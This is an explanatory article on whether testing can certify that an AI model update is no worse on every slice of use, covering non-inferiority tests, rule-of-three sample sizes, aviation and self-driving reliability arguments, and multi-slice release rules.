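# Can Tests Show That an AI Update Is No Worse in Any Area of Use?

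## What a no-regression claim says and how a test can support it

An update that improves an AI system overall can still make it worse in some areas of use. Software engineers call such a worsening a regression. A no-regression claim is a developer's claim that, in every area of use, the updated version awaiting a release decision (the candidate) fails no more often than the version now in service (the incumbent). Each area of use is a slice, such as a language, a type of task, a group of users or, for a driving system, a type of road.

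Suppose people use an assistant in 50 areas, with equal traffic in each. The incumbent gives a seriously wrong answer to 1 request in 1,000 in every area. The candidate lowers this to 0.8 in 1,000 in 49 areas but raises it to 5 in 1,000 in the last, say questions about medicines in Swahili. The average rate falls from 1 to about 0.88 per 1,000, so the developer can truthfully report 12% fewer serious failures, even though people who ask about medicines in Swahili get five times as many. The Swahili rate would have to reach 10.8 in 1,000 to cancel the gains elsewhere.

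The no-regression claim rules this out by putting a condition on every slice separately:

$$p_s^{\text{candidate}} \le p_s^{\text{incumbent}} + \varepsilon_s \quad \text{for every slice } s$$

Here $p_s$ is the failure rate on slice $s$, the probability that one independent test of the system (a trial) drawn from that slice ends in failure. The tolerance $\varepsilon_s$ is the largest worsening the claim allows, and the developer fixes it before the test. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) write the same condition in terms of scores, where higher is better: the candidate's expected score may fall below the incumbent's by at most $\varepsilon_s$ on any slice. With a tolerance of 0.5 in 1,000, the assistant's candidate could fail up to 1.5 times in 1,000 on Swahili medicine questions. It fails 5 times, so the claim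 is false regardless of the results in the other 49 areas. As Zhang and colleagues stress, the claim covers only the listed slices and the kind of use from which the trials came, not unlisted slices or use that changes later.

### Three claims that sound similar

The claim that a candidate is no worse on average is the easiest to test, but as the example showed, it does not rule out a regression in any one slice. A no-regression claim also does not imply that the average is no worse. If every slice gets worse by slightly less than its tolerance, the no-regression claim is true even though the average has gone down. A developer who needs both claims has to certify the average as an extra item, which Zhang and colleagues recommend.

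A developer might instead claim that the candidate's failure rate is below a fixed cap, say 1 in 1,000, on every slice. This claim doesn't compare the candidate with the incumbent. A candidate that fails once in 2,000 requests meets the cap, but if the incumbent failed once in 100,000, users now see fifty times as many failures. A candidate that exactly matches a poor incumbent may miss the cap without any regression. Caps are popular partly because they take fewer prompts to test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives figures for a harmful-output rate of 1 in 100. Supporting a cap at that rate takes 299 prompts with no harmful output, while an 80% chance of detecting that another model has half that rate takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

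A cap on the candidate's failure rate can replace the comparison in one case. If the developer can show that this rate is below the tolerance $\varepsilon_s$, it does not need to test the incumbent. The incumbent's failure rate cannot be below zero, so the candidate's rate must also be below $p_s^{\text{incumbent}} + \varepsilon_s$.

The strictest of the similar claims is that the new version correctly answers every question that the old version answered correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call each answer that breaks this rule a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives a recent example. Asked which animal on Earth is the loudest, the language model Qwen2.5 picked the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and its successor Qwen3 picked the howler monkey.

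Almost every update causes some negative flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random values used to start training. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If only the first copy was right in half of those disagreements, replacing it with the second turns 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong without changing the accuracy. In language tasks, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* that an update raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.82% of the items, eight times the gain. The problem persists in newer models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studies models that judge how relevant search results are, measures losses of prior capability in a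 similar way. It reports a rate of 4.8% for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 with a simple prompt, and 11.5% with a more complex, rubric-based one.

These percentages aren't directly comparable because their denominators differ. Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the total number of test items, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number the old model got right. The 5.2% above would be 6.6% by Sheng and Lu's method.

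If an update caused no negative flips on any possible input, no slice would get worse. But a slice can keep the same failure rate while some right answers become wrong and an equal number of wrong ones become right. An assistant that picks its words partly at random flips some of its own answers when asked the same question twice, even without an update. A customer whose software depends on particular answers therefore can't rely on a no-regression certificate alone and has to check for flips separately.

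### False certification and power

A developer can't observe a failure rate directly, so they have to decide from the results of a limited number of trials. They may accept an update that is worse or reject one that isn't.

False certification means certifying a candidate that is actually worse than the tolerance allows on some slice. Testers usually choose a test that keeps the probability of this below a small limit, often 5%. To certify a candidate, the data must rule out a worsening beyond the tolerance, and failing to find one is not enough. Statisticians call a test based on this principle a non-inferiority test.

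Power is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes. A developer could avoid false certification by never certifying anything, but that policy would have zero power. Real tests with too little data come close to this. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, further training raised the average accuracy of small networks that read handwritten digits, but no candidate passed in any of the five runs. With only 35 to 37 test images for each digit, the data could not rule out a drop of three percentage points, the tolerance, on any single digit.

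With a tolerance of zero, the claim means exactly "no worse". If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent on some slice, the claim is true, but a test with a 5% limit on false certification will certify it at most 5% of the time, no matter how many trials the developer runs. The limit has to hold for every worse candidate, including one with a single extra failure in a billion requests. For any number of trials, some difference in failure rate is so small that the slightly worse candidate and the equal one produce practically the same results. So a test that passes the slightly worse one at most 5% of the time also passes the equal one at most 5% of the time. More trials shrink the difference at which this happens, but never to zero.

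Medical statisticians have faced the same problem. Schumi and Wittes (2011) note in *Through the looking glass* that only an infinite sample could show two treatments to be exactly equivalent, so investigators choose a margin, which is the same thing as a tolerance. Zero tolerance still works on a slice where the candidate is truly better, because enough trials will show the improvement. It also causes no problem if the candidate is identical to the incumbent, because no test is needed. Problems arise on slices that an update barely affects, and these may well be the majority in an assistant with 50 areas of use.

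So the developer needs a tolerance above zero, but should not set it at whatever the test budget can manage. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns drug companies against setting their tolerance, called the margin, in this way. If a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a difference that matters to patients, the company should admit that it cannot show what it set out to show, rather than pick an arbitrary margin that it can meet. For safety comparisons, the agency wants the margin to be based on an acceptable increase in risk. Small tolerances also add up. Schumi and Wittes describe "biocreep", in which drug B is acceptably close to drug A, drug C is acceptably close to B, and C may be no better than a placebo. If an assistant's failure rate rises by the full tolerance of 1 in 10,000 at each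 of ten updates, it ends up with one extra failure per 1,000 requests, even though every update passed.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

The simplest test that can support any of this is the zero-failure test: run $n$ trials on a slice and certify only if none of them fails. If the candidate's failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, each trial is clean with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ are clean with probability

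$$(1-p)^n .$$

Suppose the developer wants to certify that the rate is below some bound $p_0$. The candidates that must not pass are those with a rate of $p_0$ or more, and among these the one exactly at $p_0$ has the best chance of a clean run. Keeping that chance to 5% means requiring $(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\ln(1-p_0)$ is negative, so that dividing by it reverses the inequality, gives

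$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p_0)} .$$

To certify at 95% confidence that the failure rate in one area is below 1 in 100, a developer needs 299 trials without a failure. A bound of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 needs 29,956. Certifying the 1 in 10,000 bound in each of the assistant's 50 areas takes about 1.5 million trials in total.

The formula fixes the risk of false certification and leaves power to depend on how good the candidate really is. With 2,995 trials and a bound of 1 in 1,000, the chances of passing are these:

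| Candidate's true failure rate | Chance of 2,995 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A candidate with half the permitted failure rate fails the test almost four times out of five. To pass reliably, it needs a failure rate many times lower than the bound, and lower still if all 50 slices have to pass together.

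For small $p_0$, $\ln(1-p_0)$ is close to $-p_0$, and $\ln(0.05)$ is close to $-3$, so $n$ is roughly $3/p_0$. Equivalently, after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of more than 30 patients.

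*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand that closely resembles an AI update. A contrast agent that radiologists have long injected causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. That limit is twelve times the old agent's known risk, so the new agent could be much worse even though no patient in the report reacted.

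Bringing the bound down to the old agent's 0.15% would take 1,996 patients without a reaction. But if the new agent is exactly as safe as the old one, that many patients will have three reactions on average, and the chance of none is 5%, which is the zero-tolerance problem again. If the investigators accept a doubling of the risk, to 0.3%, 998 patients without a reaction are enough. An equally safe agent has about a 22% chance of achieving that, which is better but still too low for a usable test.

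A single failure is enough to fail the zero-failure test. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound can still be used when failures occur. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. If the developer decides beforehand to allow one failure, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995, and allowing two takes about 6,300.

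The 95% in all these calculations describes the test, which passes a candidate whose failure rate is at the bound no more than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular candidate's failure rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that expresses what someone believed before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results to give a posterior, which expresses what the same person should believe afterwards. A convenient prior for trials that either fail or do not is the beta distribution, whose two parameters $a$ and $b$ have the same effect as $a$ failures in $a+b$ earlier trials. After $r$ failures in $n$ new trials, the parameters become $a+r$ and $b+n-r$.

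The contrast agent example shows how much the prior matters. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below five times that figure. This prior carries about as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 actual patients are included, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%, which is less than the old agent's 0.15%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% from the same 167 patients. There is no neutral prior to use instead when the data contain no failures. A uniform prior nearly reproduces the rule of three, while other priors that statisticians also regard as uninformative can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

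People disagree about whether evidence of this kind can ever support a no-regression claim. The most pessimistic view is that serious failures are too rare to detect in any feasible number of trials, so assurance has to come from something other than testing. Others think the claim becomes testable if the developer fixes a list of slices and tolerances in advance and keeps the old version whenever the new one does not pass. Advocates of pooling would estimate the failure rate on one slice partly from results on other slices, or from the previous version's long record. Some researchers would change how they sample the model so that rare failures happen often enough to count, then scale the measured rate back down. Others would continue certification during a staged release, because real use supplies far more trials than a laboratory can.

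## The view that testing cannot reach the rates that matter

The pessimistic view took shape around 1990, when airliners were starting to depend on software for flight control. The US aviation regulator wanted catastrophic failure conditions on a civil airliner to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list other targets from that time, the strictest of which was $10^{-12}$ per hour for a processor on urban trains. They thought the airliner figure reasonable, though such numbers look absurd. At $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft probably has many systems that could cause one. The official figure did not cover software faults. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this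 exemption because the other sources of risk had to meet a numerical target.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes AI regulation modeled on the aviation figure. Society would decide which failure rate it will accept, and the developer would then have to show that the system stays below it. The pessimists worry that society may well choose a rate that no test can confirm.

### A billion hours without a failure

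In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would have to wait for failures. A flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a single computer on a test bench would run for about 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 computers running side by side, the first failure would come after 114 years on average. To reliably tell this computer from one ten times worse, the testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years on average.

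Testers can count failure-free hours instead. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate $\lambda$ and watches it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. If the observer starts with a flat prior over $\lambda$, the posterior density is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

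For $t = t_0$ this is one half, so a system must already have run for a billion hours without failure to justify even odds that it will do so for another billion.

An observer with a more favourable prior needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from the prior rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the testers can only run it for a thousand. An observer who believes it meets that requirement after a failure-free test must have given it a 46% chance beforehand, so the test raised their estimate by four percentage points.

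Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults early, and those that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

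Each fix is also an update, and Littlewood and Strigini saw that it raises the no-regression problem. To be confident that a repaired program is at least as reliable as before, one has to be confident that the repair introduced no new fault. The only way they could see to gain that confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. They also found the demand that a new computer "must not make the risk level any worse" less clear than it sounds. A new alarm system may miss fewer dangers but give more false alarms, and whether that is worse depends on how its operators respond.

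Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote doesn't solve the problem, because testing can't establish that the versions fail independently at very low rates. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would allow. At very low rates, a test can easily miss such failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli call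 the situation a "terrible bind" because engineers want to use computers where lives depend on them but have no feasible way to establish that the computers are reliable enough.

### The floor under every black-box test

No test needs fewer trials than the zero-failure test if the trials are independent and the test treats the system as a black box, so the test's result depends only on which trials failed.

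Let $p_0$ be the lowest failure rate that the test must not certify. Take any procedure, with any rule for when to stop, and suppose that it certifies a system after $n$ trials if all of them are clean. Now apply it to a system that fails at rate $p_0$. With probability $(1-p_0)^n$, the first $n$ trials of this system are clean too. The record up to that point is then identical to the record of a flawless system, so the procedure takes the same steps: it continues at every earlier look and certifies after trial $n$. Therefore

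$$P(\text{false certification}) \ge (1-p_0)^n .$$

If the true failure rate is $p_0$, the chance of certification after $n$ clean trials is $(1-p_0)^n$, and any other record that leads to certification adds to the total chance. Keeping that total to 5% therefore requires $(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05$, which is the condition behind the zero-failure formula. Checking the results daily or stopping early doesn't lower the requirement of 29,956 clean trials for a bound of 1 in 10,000.

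A procedure could also decide partly at random. If it certifies a clean run of $n$ trials with probability $q$, then by the same argument its false-certification probability is at least $q(1-p_0)^n$. With only 1,000 trials, a bound of 1 in 10,000 and a 5% limit on false certification, $q$ can be at most about 5.5%. Even a candidate that never fails, and so always produces a clean run, would pass at most about one time in eighteen.

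If the developer knows the incumbent's failure rate, $p_0$ for a no-regression claim is that rate plus the tolerance, $\delta$. When the incumbent almost never fails, $p_0$ is close to $\delta$, so the developer needs about $3/\delta$ trials without a failure on every slice.

The proof does not rule out using information from outside the test, such as a prior or results from other slices, or changing the trials so that a bad system fails more often in the test than in use. Without one of these, the developer has to run more trials or accept a larger tolerance.

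### Driving to safety

The best-known application to AI is a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

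A car that is only somewhat safer than human drivers will cause some deaths over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also calculate how many miles it takes to demonstrate an improvement:

$$n = \lambda_1 \left( \frac{z_{\text{conf}} + z_{\text{power}}}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1} \right)^2 .$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the human rate per mile, $\lambda_1$ is the car's true rate, and the two $z$ values are points on the normal curve, 1.645 for 95% confidence and 0.842 for 80% power. A car that is 20% safer would need about 11 billion test miles, or roughly 500 years of driving by the same fleet. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion. Just estimating the car's fatality rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate, takes 8.8 billion miles.

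More common events need far fewer miles:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show the rate is no higher | Miles to show that a 20% safer car is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The formula behind the last column is unreliable for very safe cars because it uses a normal approximation, which needs a fair number of events. For a car ten times safer than human drivers, it gives about 70 million miles for deaths, well below the floor of 275 million.

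Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test could reduce the required mileage if society agreed to accept cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers. By their formula, if a car is in fact 20% safer than human drivers, a 20% tolerance lowers the requirement from 11 billion miles to 2.8 billion, which is still far too many to drive before release.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since reported 271 million driverless miles, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost exactly RAND's smallest figure for deaths, but Waymo accumulated the miles after deciding to put the cars on the road. Comparisons of common events have become practical, as the table suggests they would. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes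 per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

Updates make the problem harder because the miles already driven tested the old software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a test car caused a death, the resulting redesign could make the earlier fatality data obsolete. They confirm RAND's figure of 275 million miles but object that it ignores everything the developer knew about the car before it went on the road. One of the paper's co-authors nevertheless defends this kind of best-case calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list. The co-author argues that a safety claim is overoptimistic if it fails even when all the evidence counts in full, and that people still make such claims.

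### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur reaches a similar limit by asking how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. On the first, it produces harmful output at an elevated rate $p$. On the second, it does so at an acceptable rate $rp$, where $r$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. A value of $r = 0.5$ means that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

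$$\Lambda = \left( \frac{1-p}{1-rp} \right)^n .$$

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by $\Lambda$ gives the posterior odds, so a result with $\Lambda$ near 1 barely changes the odds. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 and $r = 0.5$, $\Lambda$ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 44%.

Suppose a decision requires $\Lambda$ to be no greater than some threshold $\tau$, where $\tau = 0.5$ means that a clean result at least halves the odds. Taking logarithms gives

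$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p)/(1-rp)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p(1-r)} .$$

The approximation holds because the logarithm in the denominator is close to $-p(1-r)$ when $p$ is small. If the alternative is a flawless model ($r=0$) and $\tau$ is 0.05, the formula gives $3/p$, which is again the rule of three.

Kaur then fixes the largest feasible number of trials, $N_{\max}$, and solves for the harm rate:

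$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)} .$$

With 100,000 trials, $\tau = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur proves that some feasible number of clean trials meets the threshold for any elevated rate above the boundary, and that no feasible number does for any rate below it, however varied the prompts are. Both theorems assume roughly independent trials and a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Procedures that are better at eliciting failures would move the boundary.

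The figure of 1.4 in 100,000 is rather lenient, since halving the odds is a weak standard for a serious harm. Kaur derives $\tau$ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds are even, $\tau$ should be 0.01, which raises the boundary to about 9 in 100,000. The budget matters just as much, because a developer who can run 10 million trials lowers the boundary a hundredfold.

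Kaur is not pessimistic about testing for common failures. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model has that rate, and 520 reduce them by a factor of almost 14. Kaur also says that, at this rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results point towards the safer hypothesis, because a model with the elevated rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, not one or none. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean benchmark can outweigh a discovered failure. At 1 in 10,000, a single harmful output does point to elevated risk, and it carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

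### Fifty slices at once

The calculations so far have covered one failure rate at a time, but the assistant has 50 areas of use, each with a bound of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the candidate fails only once in 100,000 requests in every area. It then passes the zero-failure test in any one area with probability 0.74. If the trials in different areas are independent, it passes in all 50 with probability $0.74^{50}$, or about 3 in 10 million. The developer would run 1.5 million trials and almost certainly reject a candidate whose failure rate is a tenth of the bound in every area. To have an 80% chance of passing everywhere, the candidate would have to fail less than once in about 6.7 million requests, which is about 670 times lower than the bound.

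Allowing a few failures on each slice, at the price of more trials, helps a great deal. For the same candidate and the same 5% limit, the trade looks like this:

| Failures allowed per slice | Trials per slice | Trials in total | Chance of passing all 50 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1.5 million | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 2.4 million | 1.3% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3.1 million | 27% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 3.9 million | 66% |
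| 4 | 91,500 | 4.6 million | 88% |

So running about three times as many trials makes a hopeless test usable, at least for a candidate that is ten times better than it needs to be.

Whether 4.6 million trials are feasible depends on how quickly testers can run them. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can reach very low failure rates if a system handles few inputs in use and testers can run each input quickly. By their method, a flight computer that processes ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing, while a system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs 1.3 years. An assistant is closer to the second case, because a developer can run many requests at once and count failures per request instead of per hour. The aviation argument therefore applies to failures that matter at one in a billion, but it doesn't transfer directly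 to a bound of 1 in 10,000 requests.

Each answer also has to be graded as a success or a failure. With millions of answers, another program will do most of the grading, and its errors will affect the result. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, even a flawless candidate will have a measured failure rate right at the bound. If it misses half of the real failures, it will let through candidates that fail twice as often as the bound allows. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judge of correct answers could be trusted.

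### What the pessimists would rely on instead

Littlewood and Strigini advise engineers to avoid needing such low failure rates from software. They cite a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs more safety, its designers have to add separate protection. Where safety depends more on software, they favour simple designs, small changes from trusted versions, and critical functions kept apart from everything else. *Design for Validation* builds a method on the same idea, that engineers should design a system so that others can rigorously validate it. Its cautionary example is the Airbus A320, which Britain's aviation authority certified even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

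Mathematical proof can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, start from the figure of about 3 billion clean runs for a failure rate of $10^{-9}$. If a proof rules out failure on every input outside a region that accounts for a fraction $w$ of real use, testers need to sample only from that region, and the required number of clean runs falls from $3/10^{-9}$ to $3w/10^{-9}$. That is 3 million runs if the region accounts for one input in a thousand, and 3,000 if it accounts for one in a million. Their tool, which combines proof and sampling in this way, determined the failure rate exactly for 59 of 126 small benchmark programs.

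But these alternatives also rest on assumptions that nobody has tested to the required level. Ray and Thakkar's calculation assumes that the distribution of real inputs is known exactly, and their tool handles deterministic programs with integer arithmetic, which are very different from a language model. A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

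A good development record is weak evidence too. If a method has produced an adequate system in all $n$ of its past uses, an observer who started with no opinion about the method would put the probability that it succeeds next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten uses, the chance that the next system is inadequate is still about 8%. A good record and a clean test together give more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judge the gain to be small.

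The pessimists mostly accept these objections. Butler and Finelli write that for very low failure rates, even the choice between formal proof and running several versions of the software that vote on the output must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Some people in aviation cited the impossibility of proving $10^{-9}$ as a reason to certify software on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reject this. They prefer an explicit statement of how little confidence the evidence supports, so that society can decide whether to accept the risk. They also deny having set a universal limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, as some readers thought they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can pay for.

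For systems built on machine learning, design evidence is harder to get. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019 that engineers could not prove that the learned parts of a self-driving car were correct. They suggested basing prior confidence on a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. But how often that subsystem succeeds depends on the situations the learned part puts it in. An update to the learned part changes those situations, so the subsystem may become less reliable even if it is unchanged.

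## The view that the claim can be certified for a fixed list of slices

The pessimists' arguments are strongest for failures as rare as one in a million. Many updates do damage that is far more common, such as a drop of several percentage points in one language. Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer can rule out regressions of that size with standard statistical tools, as long as they fix the terms in advance and keep the old version whenever the evidence falls short. The procedure has five steps:

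1. The developer keeps an exact copy of the incumbent and writes down the slices, the scoring method, the tolerances and the acceptable probability of false certification.
2. They try out as many candidates as they like on development data, then freeze one.
3. They run the incumbent and the frozen candidate on the same fresh inputs, which played no part in the search.
4. They apply a non-inferiority test to each slice.
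5. If every slice passes, they release the candidate. If any slice fails, they keep the incumbent, and the attempt is over.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these parts is new. Drug companies already run non-inferiority trials under official guidance, such as the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) in the United States.

Keeping the incumbent needs no test, because it cannot be worse than itself. A developer with too little data will therefore miss improvements, but the risk of releasing a regression stays below the limit. However, if the assistant's candidate update prevents serious harm in 49 areas but falls just short of certification in the last, users in all 50 keep the old version and its failures.

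The old version also has to remain available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays, followed commercial models through several updates. During the study, the provider of Claude Sonnet 4 restricted access to the model for accounts like the researchers' own. A customer in that position cannot go back to the old version.

### Why "no significant harm found" is the wrong rule

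Finding no statistically significant worsening in testing is not enough to justify releasing an update, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example. A candidate's true score on some slice is 0.20 lower than the incumbent's, and the tolerance is 0.05, so the developer should not release it. But the developer doesn't know the true change, only a measured change that is normally distributed around it with a standard error of 0.10.

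A developer testing for significant harm adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured change and blocks the release only if the result is below −0.05. The update is therefore released if the measured change is above about −0.21, which happens with probability 0.558. In a non-inferiority test, the developer subtracts the 1.645 standard errors instead and releases the update only if the result is above −0.05. The measured change must therefore be above about +0.11, which happens with probability 0.00083.

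The amount of data affects the two rules very differently. Here is the chance of releasing the same harmful candidate when the developer has a quarter of the data, which doubles the standard error, or four times as much, which halves it:

| Rule | A quarter of the data | Original example | Four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless harm is significant | 81% | 56% | 9% |
| Release if the measured change is within tolerance | 23% | 7% | 0.1% |
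| Release if the non-inferiority test passes | 0.8% | 0.08% | under 0.001% |

Under the first rule, a developer who wants to release the update has the best chance of doing so by testing less. The usual correction for running many tests makes this problem worse because it requires stronger evidence of harm to block a release. With the standard correction for 50 slices, the harm to the slice in the original example goes undetected 94% of the time.

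*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a testing framework for AI agents, defines a regression as a statistically significant degradation, but adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few trials to tell. This helps only if an inconclusive verdict blocks the release. Reaching a conclusive verdict can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 trials per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

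The essay-grading study shows that failing to prove two versions alike is not the same as proving they differ. Its researchers announced in advance that they would test whether each of five updates left a standard measure of agreement between graders practically unchanged. None passed. For four, the data also showed that agreement had changed. For the fifth, an update of Meta's Llama, the 90% interval for the change ran from −0.013 to +0.030, so the test could neither confirm nor rule out a change.

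An equivalence test like this one also rejects improvements, and agreement had risen in two of the four clear cases. A no-regression claim depends only on the lower end of the interval. By that standard, the two improved models would pass at any tolerance, and the Llama update would pass at 0.02.

### Fifty tests at the ordinary level

If 50 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, using a formula from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of tests, so each of the 50 is allowed a 0.1% chance of a false pass.

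A developer who releases only if all 50 slices pass doesn't need this correction. Each slice's test produces a p-value $p_s$, the probability of a result at least as favourable if the candidate were worse by exactly the tolerance. The slice passes if $p_s$ is at most 0.05. Now suppose the candidate is unacceptable. Then on at least one slice, call it $s^*$, it is worse than the tolerance allows. The developer can't release the candidate unless $s^*$ passes along with all the others, so

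$$P(\text{release}) \le P(p_{s^*} \le 0.05) \le 0.05 .$$

The other 49 slices can only lower the probability of release. The proof works for any number of slices and doesn't assume that their results are independent. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test.

The proof assumes that the developer adopts the candidate on every slice or on none. A developer might prefer to use the candidate on the slices that pass and send requests on the others to the incumbent, which would keep the improvements in the other 49 areas when one fails. But then a single false pass makes some slice worse. If the candidate is just beyond the tolerance everywhere and the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is again 92%, so the developer has to correct for all 50 tests. A developer who publishes a bound on the change in each area and wants all 50 bounds to be correct at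 once needs the same correction.

### The price in power

The number of slices still matters because any slice can block an acceptable candidate. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify handles this in online experiments, which compare users who receive a change with users who don't. Each experiment has "guardrail" metrics that must not worsen by more than a set tolerance. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time.

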